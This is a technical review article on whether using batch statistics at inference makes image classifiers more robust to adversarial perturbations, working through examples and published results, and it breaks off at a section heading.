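# Batch statistics at inference as a defence against adversarial inputs, and the cost of serving one request at a time

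## Batch normalisation, its inference modes and the attacks

Batch normalisation is a neural network layer that rescales the numbers passing through it to have roughly zero mean and a standard spread. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up training. Adding the layer more than halved the number of training steps their image classifier needed, and combining it with a higher learning rate and a few other changes cut the number by a factor of fourteen. Most leading image networks of the following years used it.

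With batch normalisation, a network's output for one image during training depends partly on the other images in its batch. Engineers normally switch this dependence off after training, but leaving it on may make the network more robust to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, to make the model err. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) found that their networks classified more of these inputs correctly with the dependence left on.

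### The layer

An image network consists largely of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. That grid is a channel, and the numbers in it are activations. A batch is the set of inputs the network processes together. With 32 images in the batch and channels of 14 by 14 positions, each channel has 32 × 14 × 14 = 6,272 activations across the batch.

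For each channel separately, batch normalisation takes the mean μ and the variance σ² of all those activations, and turns every activation x into

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

The small constant c prevents division by a number close to zero when the variance is tiny. Papers usually write it as ε, but the literature on attacks uses that letter for something else. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β as ordinary weights, with one pair per channel. They are included because forcing every channel to zero mean and unit variance could limit what the network can express. If a channel is best left unchanged, training can set γ to its standard deviation and β to its mean, which undoes the normalisation.

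Suppose a batch has four inputs and a channel has only one position, with activations 2, 4, 4 and 10. Their mean is 5 and their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 25) / 4 = 9, so the standard deviation is 3. With γ = 1, β = 0 and c too small to matter, the outputs are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Replacing the last input with one whose activation is 6 lowers the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to 1.41. The output for the first input then moves from −1 to −1.41, even though that input hasn't changed.

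### Running averages, and why they became the default

A trained network often has to classify a single image, and then there may be no batch to take a mean over. The usual remedy is to collect the statistics in advance. After every training batch, the layer updates a running average of each channel's mean, and another of its variance:

stored value ← (1 − m) · stored value + m · batch value

PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, sets m to 0.1 by default, which gives the latest 22 batches about 90% of the weight (*Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*). If the running mean was 6 and the running variance 4 before the example batch arrived, they would become 5.9 and 4.8. PyTorch normalises the batch with the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of activations, which is 9 in the example, but it updates the running variance with the same sum divided by one fewer, which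 is 12. Using 9 for both would have given a running variance of 4.5. With thousands of activations per channel, the difference is negligible.

Running averages lag behind a network that is still changing. Wu and Johnson (2021), in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with very large batches. They compared running averages with statistics recomputed from 10,000 images with the weights fixed. After thirty epochs (passes through the data), the error rate was 52.8% with running averages and 39.4% with recomputed statistics. After a hundred epochs, when training ended, the rates were 24.0% and 23.7%. For a finished model, then, running averages usually work almost as well as recomputed statistics. The exception in their experiments was a network that had normalised over only two images at a time during training, which had an error rate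 of 35.5% with running averages and 32.0% with recomputed statistics.

Stored statistics are channel means and variances fixed before deployment, however they were obtained. Ioffe and Szegedy chose them for inference because "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". The same image then gets the same answer no matter who else is using the service. Wu and Johnson go further, arguing that using statistics from the test batch is often not legitimate at inference because the model no longer processes each sample independently.

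Fixed statistics also make inference faster. Once μ and σ² are constants, the formula simplifies to y = a·x + b, with a = γ / √(σ² + c) and b = β − a·μ. Because a convolution is linear, engineers can fold a and b into the weights and bias of the preceding convolution and remove the batch normalisation layer. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that batch normalisation then adds no computation at inference, whereas methods that compute statistics for each sample do. Engineers can't remove the layer this way if the statistics come from the test batch, because a and b can't be computed until the batch arrives.

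### Where the layer survives in 2026

Batch normalisation suits small devices because it needs no separate layer at inference, and it still matters most in the convolutional vision models that run on them. The YOLO family of real-time object detectors adopted it with YOLOv2 in 2017, according to *YOLO26* (2025), an overview of the family's newest version. That version came out in January 2026 and was designed for edge devices, which run the model on site rather than in a data centre. *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?* (2026) tests it on a typical edge task, detecting dead fish with the modest computers available on a fish farm.

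Not all vision models use batch normalisation. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that classical vision transformers keep layer normalisation and that many image generators use group normalisation, neither of which needs a batch.

Large language models have no batch statistics to switch on at inference, because they normalise each token's vector using only the numbers inside that vector. (A token is a word or piece of a word, which the model represents as a vector.) Most of the openly released models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its own entries. RMSNorm works identically in training and at inference and does not depend on batch size, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains of layer normalisation, a related, older method.

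### Stored, batch and blended statistics

Someone who deploys a network with batch normalisation can fill in μ and σ² in several ways. Stored statistics are the default. Batch statistics are the means and variances of the inputs that the network is processing together at inference, computed just as in training. Blended statistics are a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the stored values:

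μ = w · μ(stored) + (1 − w) · μ(batch)

σ² = w · σ²(stored) + (1 − w) · σ²(batch)

Setting w = 1 uses only the stored statistics, and w = 0 uses only the batch statistics. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) used this blend to help classifiers cope with non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather. They set w = N / (N + n), where n is the number of test images and N is the number of images that the stored statistics should count for. For batches of fewer than 32 images, they suggest an N between 8 and 128.

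Suppose the example channel has a stored mean of 6 and variance of 4 after training, and receives the activations 2, 4, 4 and 10 at inference. With n = 4 and N = 16, w is 0.8. The last column repeats the earlier experiment of replacing the 10 with a 6.

| Statistics | Mean | Variance | Output for 2 | Output for each 4 | Output for 10 | Output for 2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 6 | 4 | −2.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
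| Batch | 5 | 9 | −1.00 | −0.33 | 1.67 | −1.41 |
| Blended (w = 0.8) | 5.8 | 5 | −1.70 | −0.80 | 1.88 | −1.90 |

Blending reduces the companions' influence but does not remove it. The first output moves by 0.20 after the swap, compared with 0.41 with batch statistics. The formula averages the statistics, not the outputs. Averaging the outputs for the first input would give −1.80 instead of −1.70.

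A real network has dozens of these layers, and each works on activations that earlier layers have already shifted, so small differences can build up with depth.

An operator can easily select a mode by accident. In PyTorch, evaluation mode uses stored statistics if the layer has any, and batch statistics if the layer was configured not to track running averages. Training mode also normalises with batch statistics, but by default it keeps updating the running averages. If an operator leaves a deployed model in training mode to get batch statistics, every request therefore changes the stored values. The layer has no setting for blended statistics, so using them takes some extra code.

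### The attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to an original image but to which the classifier assigns a label other than the original's true one. Closeness is most often defined by a limit, ε, on how much any single pixel value may change. A typical ε is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. At that size, the two images look the same to a person. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack and limit, and the figure means little unless both are stated.

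Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes can do harm because their effects add up across many inputs. A unit in a network multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the total, and the weights have average size k, the total rises by ε·k·n. When n is in the many thousands, this rise can be large even though each pixel changes very little.

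Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a whole network in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L, the measure of how wrong the model's answer is, with respect to every pixel. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening a pixel makes the answer worse, and the attacker moves every pixel by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

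With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative version of FGSM that takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and trims the total change back to the limit whenever it goes over. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They took this as evidence that attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better. PGD should never do worse than FGSM. Athalye and colleagues warn that if it does, the search has probably got stuck, and the defence may be weaker than it looks.

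Adversarial training is the main established defence. The trainer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images, so that the weights θ come to solve

minimise over θ: the average of [ the maximum of L over all changes within the limit ]

Adversarial training cut the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The extra computation happens during training; for example, Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, ran 30 attack steps to produce each batch of adversarial images. At inference the network runs as before and can still process one image at a time. It tends to lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, a limitation that the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists in its catalogue of attacks and mitigations.

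FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, and so its weights. An attacker without the weights can compute the attack on a different model and use it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works, though less well than a direct one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks and 46% against PGD on the network itself. With batch normalisation, a transfer attack can happen within a single model, because the same weights compute different functions with stored statistics and with batch statistics. An attack computed in one mode and tested in the other is therefore a transfer attack, even if the tester has all the weights.

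An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, describes evaluations without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences. Most of the defences' creators had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not well enough. When a defence uses batch statistics, μ and σ² change with the input, so an adaptive attacker computes gradients through both. The attacker either uses companion inputs like those the service will supply or sends in the companions too.

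## What batch statistics can remove from an attack

Awais and colleagues explain the benefit of batch statistics as a correction for the changes an attack makes to activations. The stored mean and variance describe clean images, so they don't fit the changed activations, and later layers receive numbers outside their usual range. Normalising with statistics computed from the attacked batch removes these changes. This explanation is exactly right for a shift that every input in the batch shares, but such a shift is probably only a small part of what a real attack does.

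### One channel under attack

Suppose a channel's activations on clean inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the same as its stored statistics. An attack raises the activation by d in k of the N inputs in a batch. Ignoring the learned scale and shift, normalizing with the stored statistics subtracts 0 and divides by 1, so each attacked input keeps the full increase of d and the clean inputs are unchanged.

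With batch statistics, the mean of the batch is dk/N, and subtracting it moves both groups:

attacked inputs: d − dk/N = d(1 − k/N)

clean inputs: 0 − dk/N = −dk/N

The variance grows as well, because the batch now contains two groups whose centres lie d apart. The spread between the groups adds (k/N)(1 − k/N)d² to the original variance of 1, so the layer then divides everything by

√(1 + (k/N)(1 − k/N)d²)

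For a shift of 0.8 standard deviations and a batch of 128, the results are:

| Attacked inputs (k) | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Shift left on attacked inputs | Shift given to clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 1.002 | 0.79 | −0.006 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 1.06 | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| 96 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.19 | −0.57 |
| 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | (no clean inputs) |

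When the attack hits all 128 inputs, batch statistics remove the whole shift. When it hits 64, half the shift remains (0.4 before dividing by the batch standard deviation and about 0.37 after), and the clean inputs shift by the same amount in the opposite direction. When it hits only one, about 99% of the shift remains. Awais and colleagues computed their batch statistics from batches of 128 attacked images, which is the best case for the defence and the bottom row of the table.

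The layer subtracts one number from every input in the batch and divides every result by another, so relative to the spread of the batch, it only moves the zero point and cannot bring attacked inputs closer to clean ones. With 64 attacked inputs, the zero point ends up halfway between the two groups, which improves results for the attacked inputs but worsens them for clean users. A malicious sender could exploit this.

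Blended statistics remove less of the shift, because with weight w on the stored values, the layer subtracts only (1 − w)dk/N. If w is 0.8, a shift of 0.8 in a fully attacked batch falls only to 0.64. All these figures also assume that the clean activations in the batch average exactly 0, an assumption that is less accurate in small batches because of sampling noise.

The same reasoning covers an attack that stretches the activations as well as shifting them. Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, show that batch statistics exactly undo any change of the form

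x → a·x + b

provided that a and b are the same for every input and every position in the channel. The batch mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ (for positive a), so both a and b cancel. Each channel may have its own a and b. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, give the same condition: the change must do no more than scale and translate the activations.

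Some natural changes come close to this. Burns and Steinhardt give the example of images that all become greener. If green used to be evidence of a frog, a slight green tint is now only weak evidence, and subtracting the new average greenness makes the channel informative again. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, re-estimating the statistics from the corrupted images raised their classifier's accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set with no such uniform change of appearance, re-estimation lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%.

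Even random noise can do damage that re-estimating the batch mean and variance does not repair. Nandy and colleagues added heavy Gaussian noise to ImageNet images and re-estimated the statistics from the noisy batches. The accuracy of an adversarially trained network rose from 0.4% to 44.9%, but that of a normally trained one rose only from 0.3% to 7.7%, so the new statistics left most of the damage to the normally trained network unrepaired.

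### Shifts that differ from image to image

PGD computes a separate gradient for every image, so it need not push a channel in the same direction each time. If a channel responds to frog-like texture, an attack on a picture of a frog will tend to lower the channel's activation, while an attack that makes the model classify a cat as a frog will tend to raise it.

When an attack perturbs every image in a batch, the shift in image i's activation can be written as m + eᵢ, where m is the average shift and the eᵢ average to zero. Subtracting the batch mean removes the common shift m but leaves each input-specific shift eᵢ. If half the images shift by +0.8 and half by −0.8, m is zero and the batch mean does not change. The variance rises from 1 to 1.64, provided that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the original activation. Dividing by the new standard deviation, 1.28, reduces each shift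 to 0.62 but shrinks the original signal by the same factor, so the attack is as large relative to the signal as before.

An attack can change every answer without changing any channel's statistics. Suppose two channels have activations (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on four inputs, and later layers assign class A when the two signs agree and class B when they differ. Both channels have mean 0 and variance 1. If an attack flips the sign of the second channel in every input, that channel still has two 1s and two −1s, so its mean and variance are unchanged. Batch statistics then give the same output as stored ones, and all four labels are wrong. Batch normalisation treats each channel separately, so it can leave a change in how channels combine fully intact.

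Real attacks alter the pattern across channels. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the last set of channels before the final classification in a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10. Clean images mostly activated the channels that count in favour of their true class, while PGD images tended to amplify the channels that count against it. These channels differ by class, so in a batch of mixed classes part of the change should cancel out in each channel's mean and so remain in the individual images.

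The change also grows with depth, so the deepest layers need the most correction. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares the activations of attacked images with those of the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction. In the final layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, the similarity under PGD fell to nearly 0.2. A shift common to all the attacked images would also lower the similarity, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the change is common to them or specific to each image.

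Shifts can also differ between positions within one image, and the layer can't correct each position separately because a channel's mean averages over positions as well as inputs. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the borders of CIFAR-10 images so that only the central quarter of the area remained. Accuracy was 65.0% with stored statistics and 52.5% with re-estimated ones. The border changed the channel means, and the layer applied the correction to the centre too, where nothing had changed.

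Finally, two distributions can share a mean and a variance and still differ in shape. In another of Burns and Steinhardt's examples, half of a class's activations cluster around −9 and half around −1, and the classifier correctly assigns negative values to that class. Then the share around −9 rises to three quarters. No individual activation becomes harder to classify, but the mean falls from −5 to −7 and the variance from 17 to 13. Restoring the old mean and variance moves the cluster at −1 to about +1.9, on the wrong side of the boundary.

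Something similar happens with clean images. Many training procedures crop images at random and pad the edges, which adds a cluster of activations that is missing at test time. When Burns and Steinhardt re-estimated the statistics from uncropped CIFAR-10 test images, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. When they applied the training crops while computing the statistics, accuracy returned to 94.8%.

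### How far attacks displace the statistics

Awais and colleagues looked for the common shift directly by running PGD-altered CIFAR-10 validation images through a trained ResNet-20. They computed each channel's batch mean and variance and subtracted the stored values. The batch and stored statistics differed, and channels with a gap in some batches tended to have a similar gap in others, although its size varied across batches and attacks.

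The repetition is evidence for a common shift, because the gaps would differ from batch to batch if the attack moved each image in an unrelated direction. But a batch mean contains only the average shift, since the input-specific parts cancel when the layer adds them up. The measurement can therefore show that a common part exists, but not what share of the attack it makes up. It also lacks a comparison with clean batches, and training crops can produce a persistent gap in the same channels without any attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Batch Normalization* (Muhammad, Shamshad and Bae, 2023), the journal version of the work, keeps the same explanation.

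Awais and colleagues found further support in adversarial training. It includes attacked images in the running averages, so the stored statistics should fit such images better and batch statistics should help less. On CIFAR-10, switching to batch statistics raised accuracy under PGD by a relative 102% after normal training and 31% after adversarial training. However, adversarial training also changes the weights. Yan and colleagues found that it brings the activations of attacked images closer to those of clean ones, which would also leave less for batch statistics to correct.

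Xie and Yuille had earlier reported a large displacement. They trained a ResNet-152 on clean and adversarial images, with separate batch normalisation layers for each kind, and compared the running means and variances in 20 randomly chosen channels. Both were larger for the adversarial images. They concluded that the two kinds of image come from different distributions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found a flaw in that comparison. The separate layers had also learned separate scales and shifts, γ and β, which change the activations that reach every later layer, so the statistics would have differed even if both sets of layers had received the same images. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using the same γ and β for both kinds of image, most of the gap disappeared.

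Another experiment compared PGD with random noise of the same maximum size, 16/255 per pixel, on a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images. Both shifted the channel statistics by about the same distance. Accuracy was 94.0% on clean images, 86.6% with the noise and 0% under PGD.

This is strong evidence that displaced statistics are not the main way attacks do harm. It is not quite conclusive, because the distance measures how far the statistics moved but not in which direction, and an attack could move them equally far in more damaging directions. But those directions would have to account for nearly all of the difference between losing 7 percentage points and losing 94.

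Zhang and colleagues also tried matching the statistics to the attack, using a network with separate layers for clean and adversarial images. With the clean layers, robust accuracy under PGD at a limit of 8/255 was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.0% when the statistics were recomputed from adversarial images. With the adversarial layers, it was 51.3% using statistics from adversarial images and 51.8% using statistics from clean images. Matching helped in neither case, which suggests that the mismatch was not the main problem. However, these statistics were fixed rather than computed from the batch under attack, so the result does not rule out the gains that Awais and colleagues measured.

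Different kinds of attack may not share a shift either. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp Norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations* reports that attacks leave distinguishable batch normalisation statistics when they limit the size of the change in different ways, such as per pixel or in total. The mean of a batch that mixes them would fit none of them exactly.

### When the common shift is the content

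Subtracting the batch mean removes a shared attack, but it also removes anything else the inputs share, including the features that identify their class. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this with two equally common classes whose activations centre on −2 and +2, each with variance 1. A classifier that divides them at 0 errs on about 2% of inputs. If seven eighths of a batch belongs to the class at −2, the batch mean is −1.5, and subtracting it moves that class's centre to −0.5. About 31% of its members then fall on the wrong side of 0. The other class moves from +2 to +3.5, further from the boundary. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation afterwards doesn't affect these errors, because it doesn't change any activation's sign.

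The effect can be severe in a real network. Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, gave a ResNet-26 batches of 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, all from one class. With stored statistics, it classified 95.0% correctly. With batch statistics, its accuracy fell by 75.1 percentage points, to about 20%. Large batches do not prevent this, because the mean of 500 images of horses is a very good estimate of the mean for horses rather than the mean for all classes.

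Most of the loss arises in the later layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which most classes share. By the last layers, a trained network has gathered each class into a tight cluster. Vianna and colleagues point out that these clusters tend to lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Subtracting one cluster's mean moves that class directly towards its decision boundary and hardly affects the others, so the class that dominates the batch is harmed most.

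An operator can limit the damage by using batch statistics only in the earlier layers. Burns and Steinhardt kept stored statistics in the last 16 of their network's 37 batch normalisation layers, and accuracy on corrupted images stayed high even when all the images belonged to one class. Vianna and colleagues instead used batch statistics in selected channels, favouring those whose statistics varied least between classes and selecting fewer in deeper layers. On clean single-class batches, this cut the loss from 75.1 to 8.0 points.

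Both remedies were designed for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and they work less well against attacks. An attack alters activations most in the deep layers, where batch statistics are also most likely to erase the class signal. Keeping stored statistics in those layers protects that signal but leaves any common shift there uncorrected.

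## The reported gains and the rival explanations

The main evidence for batch statistics as a defence comes from an experiment by Awais and colleagues. They tested trained networks with their stored means and variances, then again with the means and variances of the batch being processed, and changed nothing else. Each batch had 128 images, either all clean or all attacked.

### The gains and the cost in clean accuracy

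The network was a ResNet-18 for ImageNet and a ResNet-20 for the other datasets, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Limit ε | Clean, stored | Clean, batch | PGD, stored | PGD, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 7.7 | 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 1.5 | 32.3 |
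| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 7.3 | 18.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 19.0 |

Accuracy under PGD rose on every dataset and doubled on CIFAR-10. But the attacks on photographs were milder than usual. A limit of 0.02 allows a change of about five brightness levels, compared with the typical eight, and the ImageNet limit allows only two. Even so, the ImageNet network misclassified four in five attacked images after the switch to batch statistics.

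Clean accuracy hardly changed on the two simplest datasets, fell by 4.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 on CIFAR-100, and rose slightly on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on ordinary images rose from 7.9% to 12.8%, a 62% increase. Awais and colleagues don't explain why accuracy didn't fall on ImageNet. Part of the drop on the CIFAR datasets may come from the mismatch between cropped training images and uncropped test images, which lowered the accuracy of Burns and Steinhardt's classifier by 2.0 points. Another part may come from the noise in statistics computed from only 128 images.

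Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a fraction p of batches is fully attacked and the rest are clean. Taking the figures at face value, batch statistics raise overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 when

23.5p > 4.9(1 − p)

which means when p exceeds 17%. On CIFAR-100 the gain is 11.2 points and the cost 10.2, so p must exceed 48%. An operator who considers an error under attack worse than an ordinary one would accept a lower threshold.

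The size of the gain also depends on the architecture. On CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy rose from 25.5% to 52.5% for a ResNet-38 and from 29.1% to 55.1% for a ResNet-50. VGG networks, an older design without a ResNet's shortcut connections, gained less. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 73.4% for VGG-11 and from 53.7% to 57.6% for VGG-16. VGG-11 had less room to improve, though, and the switch removed 27% of its errors under attack, close to the 31% for the ResNet-20. For VGG-16 it removed only 8%, while clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Awais and colleagues suggest that VGG networks gained less because their design predates batch normalisation or they have more parameters, but they tested neither explanation.

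As on CIFAR-10, adversarial training shrinks the gain on CIFAR-100, where the relative improvement under PGD fell from 153% to 38%. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because adversarial training raises the starting accuracy used to calculate the percentage. The paper gives no absolute figures, but if the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had started at 50% accuracy, its relative improvement of about 30% would be 15 points, compared with 23.5 points for the normally trained network.

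### Which mode the attack targeted

The tester computes an attack from a network's gradients, and here could have used either the network with stored statistics or the same network with batch statistics. Awais and colleagues don't say which they used, and neither do Muhammad and colleagues in the abstract of the journal version. In the notes published with their code, Awais and colleagues name only the software package that supplied the attacks, advertorch. That doesn't settle the question, because the tester can set the network to either mode before passing it to the package.

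If Awais and colleagues crafted their attacks against the network while it used stored statistics, then the 23.1% on CIFAR-10 is accuracy under a direct attack, and the 46.6% with batch statistics is accuracy under a transfer attack. Transfer attacks usually do less harm, so accuracy would probably rise somewhat even if batch statistics corrected nothing. For Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy under the two kinds of attack differed by 18 points.

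Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. They attacked a VGG-11 with batch normalisation on ImageNet and cut its accuracy to 0.3%. A VGG-11 without batch normalisation scored 58.8% on the same altered images, but it was hardly any safer, since a direct attack cut its accuracy to 1.2%. The two networks were trained separately and probably differ more than two modes of one network do, so the effect in Awais and colleagues' experiment could be much smaller.

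If they instead computed the attacks through the batch statistics, both figures come from direct attacks, and the gain is evidence that the network is harder to attack in batch mode, at least with PGD.

The results fit either explanation. PGD did more harm than FGSM in every test, so the warning sign that Athalye and colleagues describe is absent, but PGD can also do more harm than FGSM in a transfer attack. The size of the batch used to compute an attack may also matter. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that large batches produce weaker attacks, which could inflate accuracy in both modes, though not necessarily by the same amount.

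### Why batch normalisation might make networks vulnerable

Awais and colleagues blame the stored statistics. Two other explanations put the cause in training, before any statistics are stored.

Galloway and colleagues blame batch normalisation itself. They trained networks with and without the layer and attacked both. On CIFAR-10, adding it to a VGG-8 raised clean accuracy from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 52.9% to 35.7%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under PGD fell from 27.1% to 10%. To check that the networks without the layer were not merely hiding their gradients, they also tried transfer attacks in both directions. The VGG-11 with batch normalisation again did worse, with 42.4% accuracy on attacks computed on the network without it, compared with 58.8% for that network on attacks computed on the normalised one.

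Galloway and colleagues propose a mechanism that starts with training, when the output for each input depends on the other inputs in its batch. This dependence grows with each layer. Batch normalisation also forces every channel to the same mean and variance, which discards information about how far apart inputs were, so a clear example and an ambiguous one can end up closer together than they should be. Galloway and colleagues add a theoretical result that gradients grow exponentially with the number of stacked batch normalisation layers. With a larger gradient, the same small change to the pixels moves the output further.

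Stacking batch normalisation layers can't fully explain the loss of robustness, because a single layer can cause it. Galloway and colleagues found that adding one batch normalisation layer to a small fully connected network for MNIST left clean accuracy at about 98% but cut accuracy under an iterative attack similar to PGD from 66.7% to 22.9%.

The other training-based explanation concerns which features a network learns. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that batch normalisation makes networks rely more on fragile features, which they call non-robust. A feature here is any number f(x) that the network can compute from an image x. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, it is useful if

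the average of y · f(x) is above zero

and robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst change δ within the limit:

the average of [ the minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is above zero

Suppose an attacker can move any feature by 1. If y · f(x) averages 3 for a feature, it still averages 2 under attack, so the feature is robust. If it averages 0.5, the attack lowers it to −0.5, and the feature becomes evidence for the wrong class. Both features help on clean images, so ordinary training rewards the network for using both.

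Benz and colleagues tested this with images whose robust features indicated one class and whose fragile features indicated another. In the first few epochs, the network with batch normalisation classified mostly by the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them. It then shifted towards the fragile features, which eventually dominated. Without batch normalisation, the network kept using the robust features and ignored the fragile ones. The images were unattacked, so the difference arose because batch normalisation changed what the network learned, not because an attack made the stored statistics wrong.

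### Comparing networks without batch normalisation

All three explanations seem to imply that networks without batch normalisation should be more robust. Awais and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 networks. One alternative to batch normalisation was Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights so that a deep network can train without normalisation.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) |
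|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 82.9 | 29.0 |
| Fixup | 91.4 | 39.0 |
| Layer normalisation | 89.4 | 30.1 |
| Batch normalisation, stored statistics | 92.1 | 23.8 |

They take batch normalisation's lower score as proof of their hypothesis, since none of the alternatives needs running averages. They also write that the alternatives always do better under attack, but in their own results Fixup scored lower than batch normalisation (17.9% against 23.7%) under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that causes an error.

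The comparison with unnormalised networks does not really test the hypothesis of Awais and colleagues. A layer with stored statistics is a fixed operation at inference, and a network without normalisation also applies fixed weights fitted to clean images. If an attack shifts its activations, nothing in the network corrects the shift. Awais and colleagues describe such networks as immune to the shift, but removing the running averages doesn't make the remaining weights suit attacked images. The difference between 29.0% and 23.8% is therefore better evidence that batch normalisation leads training to different weights, as in the other two explanations.

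Layer normalisation is a better test because it computes a mean and variance from each input at inference, so it can remove any part of a shift that all of that input's channels share. If uncorrected shifts cause much of the vulnerability, layer normalisation should beat no normalisation. If the fragile-features explanation is right, it should do worse. Benz and colleagues expected every kind of normalisation to lower robustness, because each makes it easier for training to pick up fragile features. Galloway and colleagues' argument about companions doesn't apply to layer normalisation, so on that argument alone it should do about as well as no normalisation.

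In Awais and colleagues' table, layer normalisation leads by only 1.1 points. They report one result for each network, and other figures in the paper suggest that these results vary by several points. For a ResNet-38 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, they give a PGD accuracy of 25.5% in one comparison and 20.8% in another. A lead of 1.1 points is therefore too small to support either side, and even the 6.3-point gap between layer and batch normalisation is weak evidence.

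Benz and colleagues ran the same comparison on seven combinations of dataset and network. Their PGD attack limited the total change to an image (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) to 0.25, so these accuracies can be compared only with one another.

| Dataset and network | No normalisation (%) | Batch normalisation (%) | Layer normalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG-11 | 63.9 | 51.2 | 56.8 |
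| SVHN, VGG-16 | 62.2 | 52.9 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 51.3 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 34.0 | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 30.4 | 16.8 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 19.5 | 17.4 |

Layer normalisation did worse than no normalisation in all seven cases, although it has no stored statistics to go wrong. The fragile-features explanation fits this best. But layer normalisation beat batch normalisation in five of the seven cases, by 0.3 to 6.7 points, so something specific to batch normalisation may add to the harm.

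### Correcting only the statistics

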